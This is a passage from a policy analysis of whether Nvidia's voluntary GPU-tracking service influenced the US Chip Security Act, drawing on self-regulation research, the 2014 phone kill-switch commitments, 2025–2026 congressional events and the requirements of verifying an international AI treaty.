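Two of the model's assumptions are doubtful for chip tracking: that the firms' voluntary step is binding, for example because they have built it into their production process, and that the public can see how large it is. A customer can remove the Fleet Intelligence agent, Nvidia could drop its requirement after a bill had failed, and no outsider has verified how many GPUs the service covers. If supporters of a law gave up in return for a promise that the firm later withdrew, they could end up worse off than if they had fought.

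Maxwell and colleagues tested part of their theory on 17 toxic chemicals whose release the government did not regulate. American emissions of these chemicals fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992. The researchers used membership of two conservation groups, the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council, to measure the threat of regulation in each state. States with more members per head had lower emissions relative to industrial output, even after they allowed for the possible effect of pollution on membership. This is fairly good evidence that firms do more to cut emissions when a law seems more likely. It doesn't show that their efforts stopped any laws, because the researchers measured emissions and not legislation.

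The chemical case also involved a mandate. Starting in 1987, a federal law required companies to report their releases, and the government began publishing the figures in 1989. Maxwell and colleagues cite research by Konar and Cohen, who found that the firms whose share prices fell most when the figures came out went on to cut their emissions more than others in their industry. Compulsory reporting let the public press for voluntary cuts. AI chipmakers want to keep reporting itself voluntary, so the public has no comparable figures to act on.

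A voluntary service can matter even if it only postpones a law. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, a theoretical study of how regulation, self-regulation and boycotts interact over time, finds that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delay. A few years' delay would hurt export enforcement, since a later law would not bring back chips that had already been smuggled.

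### Experiments on voters, activists and officials

These models assume that people respond to voluntary measures by asking for less regulation. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested this experimentally on voters, activists and government officials, all of whom might demand environmental rules. They recruited the activists with help from Audubon, a bird conservation organisation. They measured how voluntary environmental programmes, in which companies limited their own behaviour, changed each group's demand for government regulation.

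Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government rules, especially when every company in the industry took part. These results support the first premise of the forestalling argument, and the result for officials gives some support to the second.

The experiments are limited evidence about chips. They concerned environmental policy, on which voters may have firmer views than on export controls. They also measured what people wanted after learning about a programme, whereas a member of Congress voting on a chip bill will also have heard from the bill's sponsors, companies and the security agencies, any of whom may point out the programme's weaknesses.

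The finding about whole industries suggests that the effect should be weaker here, because Nvidia's competitors have no equivalent to Fleet Intelligence. But Nvidia dominates the market for AI chips, so a lawmaker might reasonably think that its service addresses most of the problem.

Two other studies, published in 2019, found that when companies announce changes to their practices, public support for a law requiring those changes can instead increase, although the response varied with people's political orientation. Such announcements may draw attention to the issue as one that needs regulation. So the first premise sometimes fails, and it would be risky to assume that it holds for chip tracking without asking the people concerned.

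### When a product makes a law easier to pass

A voluntary product can also help a law pass by showing that companies can comply. Opponents have a harder time arguing that a mandate would be impossible, dangerous or ruinously expensive once a leading company sells the feature and its customers use it without trouble. The Heritage Foundation used Nvidia's location monitoring this way in its case for the Chip Security Act.

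In the bargaining model, this feasibility effect changes both numbers. A company that has already written the software would pay less to comply, so C falls. But legislators can more easily support a cheaper and better-tested requirement, so p rises. If C fell from 100 to 40 while p rose from 0.3 to 0.8, the firm's expected cost would rise only slightly, from 30 to 32, but the law would be much more likely.

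A voluntary product can make a law more likely but also weaker. A company that already has the product may even come to favour a mandate, since its competitors would have to spend money to catch up, but it will probably want the mandate to match its own product closely. Legislators who need proof that a rule is workable also have reason to copy what is already on sale.

The same product can have both effects in one debate, but one can tell them apart by looking at who cites it and why. If opponents cite it as a reason to vote against a bill and undecided members agree, it is helping to forestall the law. If sponsors cite it to answer doubts about cost or technology, it is helping the law to pass.

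### Phone anti-theft tools in 2014

American phone makers and networks faced a similar choice in 2014, when officials and police wanted a kill switch that would make stolen smartphones useless. The wireless industry had been reluctant, but on 15 April its trade association, CTIA (2014), announced the Smartphone Anti-Theft Voluntary Commitment. CTIA said the commitment would protect consumers while leaving companies the "flexibility" to innovate.

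The companies promised a free tool on new models first manufactured after July 2015 for sale in the United States. Telecompaper's *US operators agree to mobile phone 'kill switch'* (2014) reported that the tool would let an owner erase a lost phone remotely and make it inoperable to anyone else. It could be preloaded, or the owner could download it. RCR Wireless' *Carriers cooperate with device makers to fight smartphone theft* noted that this fell short of the mandatory kill switch some members of Congress wanted. Critics called it too little, too late, according to Rash's *CTIA, Carriers Finally Agree to a Smartphone Kill Switch* (2014), though Rash thought it far better than nothing.

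Two states passed laws on the subject within months.

| Measure | Which phones | What they must have | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry commitment, April 2014 | New models first made after July 2015 for sale in the US | A free tool, preloaded or downloadable | Nobody outside the industry |
| Minnesota law, May 2014 | New phones made from July 2015 and sold in the state | A free tool, preloaded or downloadable | The state |
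| California law, August 2014 | Phones made from July 2015 and sold in the state | A tool included at sale, with a prompt to switch it on during setup | The state, with fines of up to $2,500 per phone |

The commitment did not stop all legislation. This is a fairly hard test for the forestalling argument, because most of the large companies took part, and the experiments by Malhotra and colleagues suggest that broad participation should have the greatest effect. The timing may explain the failure. By the time the industry made its offer, state legislators had already introduced their bills and much of the political work was done.

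There are still signs that the voluntary commitment had some influence. Nine days after the announcement, the California bill fell two votes short in the state Senate. It passed in May after its sponsor excluded tablets and moved the start date from January to July 2015, which matched the industry's timetable. The industry also lobbied against the bill directly, so we can't tell how much of this was due to the commitment. A bill for a nationwide mandate never became law, but most bills in Congress fail, and the state laws had made a federal one less urgent.

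The evidence for the feasibility effect is somewhat better. Apple put a working anti-theft lock on its phones in 2013. *Google and Microsoft fight back against smartphone thieves* (Huddleston, 2014) reports that in June 2014 both companies said they would add a kill switch to their operating systems, following Apple's success. By the time California's governor signed the law in August, the companies behind the main phone systems had built the feature or promised it, so legislators no longer had to ask whether it was possible.

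Minnesota's law required almost exactly what the industry had already promised, including the choice between a preloaded and a downloadable tool. When the companies later had to describe to the legislature how they complied, they cited their voluntary commitment. California went further and required a prompt during setup. That requirement probably affected phones elsewhere too, since a manufacturer has little reason to make a separate version for one state.

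### Did the tools reduce theft?

Companies supplied the tools. Microsoft announced that it would meet the commitment before the deadline by extending its Find My Phone feature, so that owners could erase a phone, block its use except for emergency calls and prevent a thief from setting it up again. CTIA's *Wireless Industry Delivers on Smartphone Anti-Theft Voluntary Commitment* declared the promise fulfilled and listed Apple, Google, AT&T, HTC, LG and Huawei among the participants. This is the industry's own account, and it covers what companies offered, not how many owners switched the tools on. A downloadable tool protects only the phones of people who know about it and install it, so California's setup prompt may have mattered more than the rest of its law.

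Theft fell as well. Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, estimated from surveys that thieves took 3.1 million phones in 2013 and 2.1 million in 2014. But the commitment and both state laws applied only to phones made from July 2015, so they could not have caused this fall by putting anti-theft tools on new phones. Apple's lock is a more likely cause because it was already in use. Other causes are possible, including changes in policing and the resale market.

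On this evidence, a voluntary feature could have a large effect before any law required it, so the third premise of the forestalling argument is weak for phones. The gap between the voluntary tools and the mandates was small and may have consisted mostly of owners who would not have switched the tool on without a prompt.

### Why AI chips are a harder case

A prompt or a default setting is enough to get many phone owners to use a lock that works only against strangers, because they want the protection and lose nothing by turning it on. Neither would persuade an owner who bought AI chips in order to divert them. A mandate is therefore likely to improve on a voluntary service more for chips than for phones, provided that the mandate has real penalties and someone checks compliance.

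Voluntary phone locks can also protect people who don't use them. A thief usually can't tell whether a phone's lock is on, so stealing any phone becomes less attractive as locks become common. But a company that diverts its own GPUs knows whether they are enrolled in tracking, so enrolment by honest companies does not deter it in this way.

The politics also differ. Phone theft had millions of victims, many of whom could complain to a state legislator, and laws in Minnesota and California were enough to change phones nationwide. Chip diversion has few visible victims, and export controls are a federal matter. If Nvidia's services weakened support for a law in Congress, a state could not easily pass one instead.

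Finally, people could use surveys and police reports to check roughly whether phone theft was falling. It would be much harder to check whether a voluntary chip service had reduced smuggling, because a company that helps smuggle its chips into China has no reason to report them missing.

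## What happened in Washington in 2025 and 2026

Nvidia announced its Fleet Intelligence software in December 2025. A House committee unanimously approved the Chip Security Act the following March, and by early December 2026 congressional leaders had cleared it for the annual defence bill. Congress therefore does not seem to have concluded that the software made a law unnecessary, though the software may have slowed the bill or softened its wording.

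### The first attempt, May to December 2025

Senator Cotton's bill went to the Senate Banking Committee on 8 May 2025 (U.S. Congress, *S. 1705*, 2025). Representative Huizenga introduced the House version a week later with seven co-sponsors from both parties. Nvidia maintained that year that there was no problem to solve. Huang said on a trip to Taiwan that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", as quoted by Transformer.

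The sponsors offered an incentive to cooperate. The findings in the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) predict that better chip security could allow more flexible export controls and larger shipments to partner countries. But in July the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the American chipmakers' trade body, and other industry groups asked the House Foreign Affairs Committee to reconsider the "burdensome" tracking requirements. They wanted a full review of technical feasibility before any legislation.

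That same month the White House published its AI Action Plan, which called on the government to "explore leveraging new and existing location verification features" on advanced chips. The bill's supporters have cited the plan ever since, but the government could have explored these features with volunteers, without a mandate. A year later the administration still had not publicly said whether it supported the Act, according to *Tech* (2026), a news report reposted by Senator Jim Banks' office.

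The version of the Act written for the 2025 defence bill did not become law. More is publicly known about the failure of a related measure, the GAIN AI Act, which would have made American chipmakers offer their products to US buyers before selling them to countries of concern. The Senate passed it in October 2025 as part of its own defence bill (*AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment*, Washington Technology, 2025), but negotiators left it out of the compromise text in December (*NDAA Drops AI Moratorium, TMF Renewal, but Packs Major Cyber Provisions*, MeriTalk). Eastland writes that Nvidia led the lobbying against it with White House support. Senator Jim Banks, the measure's sponsor, says the company spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists.

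Nvidia won that fight without offering a voluntary alternative. The Chip Security Act had also been pending for seven months when Nvidia announced its monitoring software. The software is unlikely to explain those seven months of delay unless Nvidia's private demonstrations influenced members of Congress, and there is no public evidence that they did.

### A unanimous vote and an industry objection

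In February 2026, *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) reported the views of a working group at the Institute for Security and Technology, a think-tank. The group's members thought the feasibility of location checks was largely settled, and that the main question might be how much oversight was worth its cost. They also thought that even a rough location signal could help officials decide which chips to investigate.

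In March the SIA, whose members include Nvidia, told Congress that the bill's requirements were new, untested and potentially unworkable, according to Infobae. The objection is somewhat reasonable for timed replies, which nobody has publicly tested against an owner trying to cheat. But the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved that month also accepted site audits, which are an established and tested method.

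The letter also counts somewhat against the forestalling argument. If the SIA, a trade body, had wanted to use Fleet Intelligence against the bill, it would have argued that existing tools made a law unnecessary. Instead, it argued that the task might be impossible, and Nvidia's product weakened that argument.

The committee approved the bill 42 to 0 on 26 March, according to U.S. House records. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), Huizenga credited the administration's technical assistance and "industry feedback". Chipmakers may therefore have softened the wording through ordinary consultation, regardless of what legislators thought of Fleet Intelligence. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, said in the same announcement that the bill advanced the AI Action Plan "by implementing location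 verification", although this version would let companies comply without it.

In May, the Congressional Budget Office published a cost estimate of the bill. *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) expected BIS to need the equivalent of ten more employees, at a total of $12 million between 2026 and 2031. It also found that the bill's mandate on private companies would cost less than $214 million a year, the office's threshold for an expensive mandate. Because exporters of advanced chips already need licences, the office does not count new licence conditions as a mandate. Its finding therefore covers only what companies that don't need a licence would spend on supplying information to the Commerce Department, and does not resolve the industry's complaint about the burden of tracking.

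By mid-July the Chip Security Act was in the manager's amendment to the Senate's defence bill, a package of changes that the bill's managers propose. The amendment also included the AI Overwatch Act, which would restrict chip sales to China, and the Match Act, which would press allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China. All three faced significant opposition in the technology industry.

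### Foster's account of what Nvidia said privately

Representative Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had been much more confident in private than the SIA was in public. In Infobae's account of the interview, he said that when asked technical questions about the bill's anti-smuggling measures, they said that of course the company could do it. Foster added that they never put this in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment and has not confirmed the story.

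Foster sponsors the bill and benefits if people believe compliance is easy, so his account warrants some caution. It could also be true and the SIA's letter still honest. The SIA represents many companies, some of which may find tracking harder than Nvidia does, and Nvidia's staff may have been thinking of audits.

If Foster is right, Nvidia's private assurance probably helped the bill, because a sponsor who knows the largest vendor can comply has less reason to concede to objections that tracking isn't feasible. Foster said he did not ask why Nvidia had not adopted tracking voluntarily if it was technically possible. The answer might have shown whether the company was withholding the feature until a law looked more likely.

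### The remote-access rule

A location check cannot detect a Chinese company that rents GPUs in Malaysia, because the GPUs never leave Malaysia. In *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, McQue (2026) describes this gap as a loophole in the restrictions on physical sales. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to close it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) says in its guidance that it already required a licence for advanced chips meant for a company based in China or owned by a Chinese parent. The new rule extends licensing to some chips with other owners. Kasanmascheff reports in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that since 19 November exporters have needed licences for certain shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in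 China and some other countries. An operator that already has covered chips can also need a licence if it starts using them to supply computing power to a Chinese company.

A rule of this kind needs a threshold for "significant" computing power, and customers can try to stay below it. Tang and Tran's working group considered a customer who splits one large job across about ten clusters. To catch that customer, a regulator might have to lower the threshold tenfold, which would require cloud companies to monitor many more lawful users.

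The department acted without waiting for a new law, but its authority over cloud services is less clear than its authority over shipments because existing controls are built around physical goods. Tang and Tran's working group thought it "quite doable" to limit access to data centres abroad by attaching conditions to chip exports. It thought restricting foreigners' use of machines inside the United States would be legally harder. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House has passed, would extend the Export Control Reform Act to cloud computing and give BIS a clearer basis for regulating remote access.

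Nvidia's public position changed quickly. On 9 November The Information reported that the company was one of the strongest lobbyists against curbs on Chinese access to American chips in overseas data centres, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Three weeks later, Nvidia announced its Fleet Intelligence requirement and promised to apply the new access rules worldwide. Business Standard reports that Nvidia also supported efforts in Congress to authorise those rules by statute.

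Nvidia accepted this restriction only after the government had imposed it, when having no restriction was no longer an option. A statute would give the company more certainty and bind its competitors too. Nvidia may also have wanted goodwill before Huang's appearance in Congress. Business Standard's account does not mention similar support for the Chip Security Act.

### What happened when Nvidia inspected Megaspeed

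The Justice Department is investigating whether Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore that was a major Nvidia customer, smuggled chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling by the company.

Nvidia had checked some of Megaspeed's shipments itself. Huang explained that chips normally arrive at a data centre inside computers that may stay boxed for weeks or months before anyone sets them up. He said that Megaspeed blocked some inspections and that "we got the impression they didn't want us to look at all the boxes" (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*). Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, then put Megaspeed on a no-sale list. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that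 Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025.

The inspections were useful even though Megaspeed obstructed them, because its refusal to open the boxes gave Nvidia a reason to stop supplying it. But Nvidia could not make Megaspeed open them or return the GPUs it already had. About a year and a half later, Nvidia still could not establish whether any had gone to China. Fleet Intelligence would not have helped with GPUs that were still in boxes.

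The outcome also depended on Nvidia's discretion, and a vendor that inspects its own customers loses revenue when it acts on its suspicions. Who was in charge of these checks at Nvidia was also unclear. Lawmakers said Huang had described Teter as responsible for export compliance, while Teter told them he was not. Nvidia has since created the post of chief compliance officer.

The reporting duty in the March 2026 version of the Chip Security Act might have brought the government in sooner, because a blocked inspection could have triggered a notice to BIS. The June version no longer guarantees that duty. On 23 November 2026, Commerce put Megaspeed on its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed 17 months earlier. The listing does not prove the smuggling allegation.

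### Huang's testimony and the state of the bills

At the same hearing, Huang acknowledged that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, but said Nvidia had not knowingly sold restricted chips to anyone who was diverting them. He attributed the problem to "our customers' customers' customer". Nvidia's neocloud requirement may not extend to a buyer that far down the supply chain.

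In his written statement, Huang said he had "come to recognize that no company alone can stop smuggling" and called for a partnership between industry and government. He thereby conceded that a vendor's service is not enough, but he did not endorse a mandate. Such a partnership could consist of voluntary information sharing, and he took no position in the statement on the Chip Security Act.

The testimony came too late to influence the last known decision on the bill. Eastland reports that Tim Scott, the Banking Committee's chairman, approved adding the three chip measures to the defence bill shortly before he opened the hearing. Scott was the last congressional leader who had to agree to this. Cotton's original bill had gone to Scott's committee 19 months earlier.

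Eastland's report that leaders have cleared the Chip Security Act for the defence bill relies on unnamed sources, and Congress's records do not yet show this. The House lists the committee vote of 26 March as the act's latest action, and neither chamber has voted on it as a separate bill.

| Measure | What it would do | Formal progress | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Require a way to detect diversion of exported AI chips | House committee approval, 42–0 | Cleared for the final defence bill |
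| AI Overwatch Act | Block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and restrict remote access | House committee approval, 42–2 | Cleared for the final defence bill |
| Match Act | Press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China | House committee approval | Cleared, with a softer rule on servicing existing machines |
| Remote Access Security Act | Let Commerce license remote access to controlled chips | Passed by the House | Not among the measures Eastland names, though the AI Overwatch Act overlaps with it |

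The chip provisions came into the final negotiations from the Senate's side. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) records that by mid-October the full House had passed its defence bill, while the Senate's had cleared only the Armed Services Committee. In November the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, was still referring to the chip restrictions as part of the Senate's version. He and the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, both wanted such restrictions in the final bill.

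The GAIN AI Act had Senate support but still failed. According to Eastland's sources, the three current measures have already got past the stage at which it failed. When Eastland wrote, both chambers still had to pass the final bill and the president had to sign it. The measures will probably become law, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

### Did the offering delay the law?

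The Act took more than a year and a half to get this far, and its requirements became easier to meet along the way. This is consistent with the claim that Nvidia's service prevented a stricter law, but it is not strong evidence. Most bills move slowly, and the administration took no clear position on this one. The administration also had reasons not to hurry, since it agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers.

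The progress of the other bills counts against the claim. The Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act entered the Senate package together in July and won clearance together in December. Only the Chip Security Act has a voluntary substitute on the market. If lawmakers had thought Fleet Intelligence was good enough, they could have dropped that act and kept the other two. Nvidia's announcement of 30 November gave them another reason to drop it, but Scott approved the measure three days later.

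An effect on the measure's wording is harder to rule out. Eastland describes it as requiring either location tracking or "inventory monitoring", and Fleet Intelligence already produces inventory reports. Legislators may have chosen terms that existing products could satisfy, but they may equally have been thinking of audits or of the industry feedback that Huizenga mentioned.

### Did the threat of law improve the offering?

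Nvidia announced its software seven months after Cotton introduced his bill. The timing is weak evidence that the bill prompted Nvidia to develop the software, because the software also has a commercial use and Nvidia has not disclosed when or why it began development.

The evidence is better for Nvidia's later decision to make the optional tool a requirement. Nvidia announced the change after leaders of both parties had backed chip restrictions and a day before Huang's first session with lawmakers. This timing fits Segerson and Miceli's bargaining model, although the offer may have come too late to stop the bill.

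Nvidia faced other threats besides the Chip Security Act. BIS had issued its remote-access rule two weeks earlier and put Megaspeed on the Entity List the week before. The Justice Department had also sent Nvidia subpoenas in its smuggling investigations, some of them months old, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). KIOS's source added that investigators did not regard Nvidia as a target. Nvidia would have had reason to tighten its controls even without a bill in Congress.

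### Did smuggling cases drive both?

Supporters of the Act have repeatedly used smuggling cases to argue for it. Moolenaar's House Select Committee on China did so in *Smuggling Case Shows Urgent Need for Bipartisan Chip Security Act*. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that the Super Micro indictment, a week before the March committee vote, had given the bill new urgency. After the Megaspeed allegations became public, Foster said they had increased his colleagues' support.

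These cases cannot explain everything Congress did. The three bills were in the Senate package in July, more than three months before the New York Times story that set off the Megaspeed controversy. In November, that controversy also included allegations of foreign espionage, which China calls unfounded. Democrats had also just won both chambers in the midterm elections. Any of these could have increased the pressure on Nvidia.

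Suspicion of diversion alone did not lead Nvidia to require tracking. The company was worried enough about Megaspeed to stop selling to it in June 2025, but it did not announce the neocloud requirement until November 2026. This was partly because Fleet Intelligence did not become generally available until May 2026. For the next six months, Nvidia had both the tool and a reason to require it, but left the choice to its customers. It announced the requirement once the suspicions were public and the government was acting on them.

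The most plausible account combines the last two explanations. Smuggling cases made government action more likely, and that prospect led Nvidia to require a product that had been optional. There is much less evidence that the product held back the law.

### What one case cannot settle

Nobody can know for certain how Congress would have treated the Act if Fleet Intelligence had never existed. Comparing it with the other two chip bills helps a little, but they differ in cost, in who opposed them and in how they would affect Nvidia's sales. The Act might have passed in 2025 without some private assurance from Nvidia that its own tool would deal with the problem.

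The result might also be different for another technology. Nvidia dominates its market and was under unusual political pressure in late 2026. A less prominent company with the same product might have satisfied lawmakers, particularly if no smuggling case had been in the news while they were deciding.

Nvidia's internal documents could be better evidence than the order of public events. Scott said at the hearing that his committee would demand that Nvidia preserve records and correspondence related to the matters under investigation. If those records cover the decision to build Fleet Intelligence or to make it compulsory, they may show whether Nvidia's executives were thinking about the Chip Security Act at the time.

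## Whether a vendor's service could serve as treaty evidence

Under export controls, only one government has to believe the evidence. The United States writes the rules, Nvidia is an American company, and a foreign buyer who dislikes the checks can choose not to buy the chips. An AI treaty would need evidence that rival governments both believe, and each would have to let the other's instruments into its own data centres.

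No such treaty exists, and proposals for one are at an early stage. But researchers have worked out in some detail what its inspectors would need, and their work provides a standard for judging Nvidia's services.

### How a treaty differs from export enforcement

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls the party that has to show it complies the Prover and the party that checks the Verifier. Under export controls, the foreign buyer is always the Prover and BIS the Verifier, but in a treaty between the United States and China, each state would have both roles.

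Treaty evidence would also have to be stronger than evidence for export controls. BIS can refuse a licence on suspicion, and if it is wrong, an honest buyer loses a shipment. A state that limits its own AI while its rival secretly carries on could lose much more, so it may not sign a treaty unless it expects to catch cheating.

Nothing that Congress or Nvidia has proposed would let a foreign government inspect American chips. The Chip Security Act covers only exported chips, and Nvidia's requirement applies only to foreign neoclouds. A Chinese negotiator would presumably ask for the same checks on data centres in the United States.

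### China's summons of Nvidia

In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export limits. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* reports that the regulator demanded documents about an alleged backdoor. Citing unnamed American security experts, the regulator claimed that the chip could be tracked and disabled remotely. Nobody has published evidence for this. Nvidia replied that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors".

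Nvidia had no way to prove its denial, since attestation cannot show what approved firmware can do. A thorough outside examination would require designs and source code that Nvidia keeps secret. In the same reply, Nvidia lists "independent validation" among the right ways to secure a product, but it doesn't offer to let a Chinese laboratory do it.

China also had reason to distrust a company's word. CPO Magazine reports that, according to documents Edward Snowden leaked in 2013, the American security company RSA accepted $10 million from the National Security Agency to put a compromised component in its products. A Chinese official who remembers this might doubt Nvidia's denial even if it is true.

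The regulator may have had other motives. The Trump administration had just allowed H20 sales to resume, and Huawei sells competing chips in China. A state that doesn't want treaty inspectors could also cite a suspicion without believing it, so the parties would need some way to test such claims.

The regulator objected to location tracking as well as remote shutdown, and location is one of the main things a treaty inspector would want to know. When news of Nvidia's location software appeared that December, TRT World reported that Beijing had questioned whether such features could give the United States access to secure systems.

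Nvidia's recent efforts to reassure Congress probably make matters worse in Beijing. Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026) reports that the company is appointing a vice-president of global intelligence and national security, who will lead a team with government experience and assess the risks customers pose. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that the company will cooperate more closely with American national security authorities.

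Each side's trust in Nvidia would depend on where the chips were. If the United States checked Nvidia GPUs in China, it could probably believe the results, but China would fear the service itself. If China checked Nvidia GPUs in the United States, it would be relying on a company under the control of the state it was inspecting. Washington could in principle order Nvidia to certify keys for GPUs that don't exist. The United States would have the same worry if it checked Huawei's chips in China.

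### Seven tests

In a RAND working paper that has not yet been peer-reviewed, Baker and colleagues divide verification into four questions. They ask whether the state used its chips as it declared, whether those uses complied with the rules, whether it also used its known data centres for something undeclared, and whether it has hidden data centres. They also consider how to protect secrets and what to do if the Verifier distrusts the chip's designer. These concerns suggest seven tests.

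| Test | Why a treaty needs it | Nvidia's services today |
|---|---|---|
| Authentic data | A state might falsify its own declarations | GPUs sign their identity and firmware, but not the agent's readings of their activity |
| Independent verifier | Neither state will let the other side's company decide the result | Nvidia decides, or supplies the values on which others decide |
| All makes of chip | A state could move forbidden work to chips that nobody checks | Nvidia GPUs only |
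| Undeclared chips | A state could hide a whole data centre | No means of detection |
| Protection of secrets | Checks must not expose models, data or code | Good for attestation, weaker for telemetry |
| No unilateral withdrawal | One party could end the checks just before it cheats | The operator can remove the agent, and Nvidia can end the service |
| Relevance to the rule | The evidence must concern what the treaty limits | The services identify chips but do not reliably show what they compute |

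### Authentic data and an independent verifier

A state can attack a chip in ways that a smuggler is unlikely to attempt. If its engineers extracted the secret key from a GPU, they could leave a small server with that key at the declared site to answer inspectors, then move the GPU somewhere else. Even timing the replies would not reveal the move, because the key would still be at the declared site.

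Security hardware has a mixed record against such attacks. Baker and colleagues describe a graduate student who used a laptop to break an Intel security module in 2020. They also cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities that became known in 2024 in its own and AMD's security technologies, including confidential computing.

But the engineers would have to extract 1,000 keys to hide 1,000 GPUs. Ansari considers physical attacks on thousands of individual chips economically implausible even for a state. He is more worried about tampering during design or manufacture, which could affect an entire production run. He argues that governance hardware doesn't have to be tamper-proof as long as tampering leaves traces that inspectors can find later, an approach similar to that of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites.

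Nvidia's services do worse on independence. Intel describes its own verification service and Nvidia's as "two independent verifiers", but Intel's cannot verify a GPU without Nvidia's help. Both companies are also American, so verification by Intel would do little to reassure China.

### A sampling example

Suppose a state declares 100,000 chips, but 1% of them are missing because it has moved them to a secret site. Inspectors choose 300 serial numbers at random and ask for proof that each chip is in place. For each choice, the chance that the chip is there is about 0.99, so the chance that all 300 are there is 0.99^300, or about 5%. The inspectors therefore find at least one missing chip with probability

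1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

The number of checks needed rises as the missing share of chips gets smaller, but it hardly depends on the total number of chips. If the state had declared a million chips and 1% were missing, 300 checks would still give a 95% chance of detecting the violation.

| Share missing | Chance that 300 checks find at least one missing chip | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
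| 1% | 95% | About 300 |
| 0.3% | 59% | About 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 26% | About 3,000 |

Baker and colleagues focus on AI projects that use thousands of chips for several months. If 3,000 of a state's million chips were missing, or 0.3%, inspectors would need to check about 1,000 chips to be likely to find a missing one.

Attestation could make these checks much less work. Instead of opening 1,000 servers, inspectors could send each GPU a nonce and time its signed reply. They would have to choose the serial numbers themselves, after the state had committed to its list, and give too little notice for anyone to move chips back.

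A single chip that fails to reply proves little, since chips break. Baker and colleagues suggest responding gradually to ambiguous findings. The Verifier could ask for an explanation, investigate the site, demand more intrusive checks or a temporary halt, and eventually impose partial penalties.

Now suppose the state has all 100,000 declared chips in place and another 20,000 at a site it never declared. Inspectors could check every chip on the list and find nothing wrong, because the list includes none of the chips at the undeclared site.

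The 95% figure is of limited value because a state that wants to cheat will use the method least likely to expose it. Baker and colleagues therefore treat a verification system as roughly as strong as its weakest part. If inspectors had a 95% chance of noticing missing chips but only a 10% chance of finding a secret data centre, their chance of catching a careful cheat would be about 10%.

Nvidia's sales records could expose some hidden GPUs. If the company shipped 120,000 GPUs to a state that declared 100,000, inspectors could ask about the difference. But the records would list smuggled GPUs under another country, and they would not include any other company's chips.

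### Chips that Nvidia did not make

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence cannot report on Huawei's chips in China or on the chips that Google designs for its own data centres. If a state had 100,000 Nvidia GPUs and 50,000 Huawei chips, a perfect result from the service would still leave a third of its chips unchecked, and the state could run any forbidden work on those.

The gap could grow. Ansari reports conflicting assessments of Chinese chipmaking. In one, it is generations behind in key areas such as the most advanced lithography, while in another, domestic designs are approaching parity with recent Western ones. He also cites a model of export controls in which overly strict rules lead the rival to develop its own chips faster. A treaty that monitored only Nvidia GPUs might have a similar effect by making every other chip more attractive.

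Huawei could offer its own service. Baker and colleagues list it among the companies that have built or announced some form of confidential computing, so its chips might eventually sign statements like Nvidia's. But Huawei would supply the keys and expected values, and the United States would have to rely on them to check China.

Even wide coverage would probably leave gaps. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) discusses Scher and colleagues' proposal for an agreement to locate and monitor a large fraction of the world's AI chips. Inspectors would very likely know about the large clusters, but a violator might still have small secret data centres. Monitoring would still be useful because researchers who secretly developed a forbidden method could not then use it in the largest data centres.

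### Secrets and withdrawal

Attestation protects secrets well because the signed report reveals nothing about the user's data or model. Baker and colleagues describe how confidential computing, which relies on attestation, could let a Verifier test a model without seeing it. Both sides would approve a test program in advance, and the hardware would run it on the encrypted model and output only a short result, such as pass or fail. The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted confidential safety evaluations with the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy technology group.

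Telemetry is more sensitive than a list of chips and their locations. A rival could use graphs of power and network use to tell when a laboratory began a large training run, and Fleet Intelligence sends these readings to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. States might therefore accept an inventory of chips but refuse to share activity data.

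The services are vulnerable to withdrawal because several parties could end the checks. An operator can remove the agent. Nvidia can discontinue a free product or revoke a GPU's certificates so that it fails attestation. The US government could presumably forbid Nvidia to serve a particular country, as it already forbids some exports. Routine access could also be a problem, as Intel warns that Nvidia's attestation service does not guarantee availability to users without an access key and may limit their requests.

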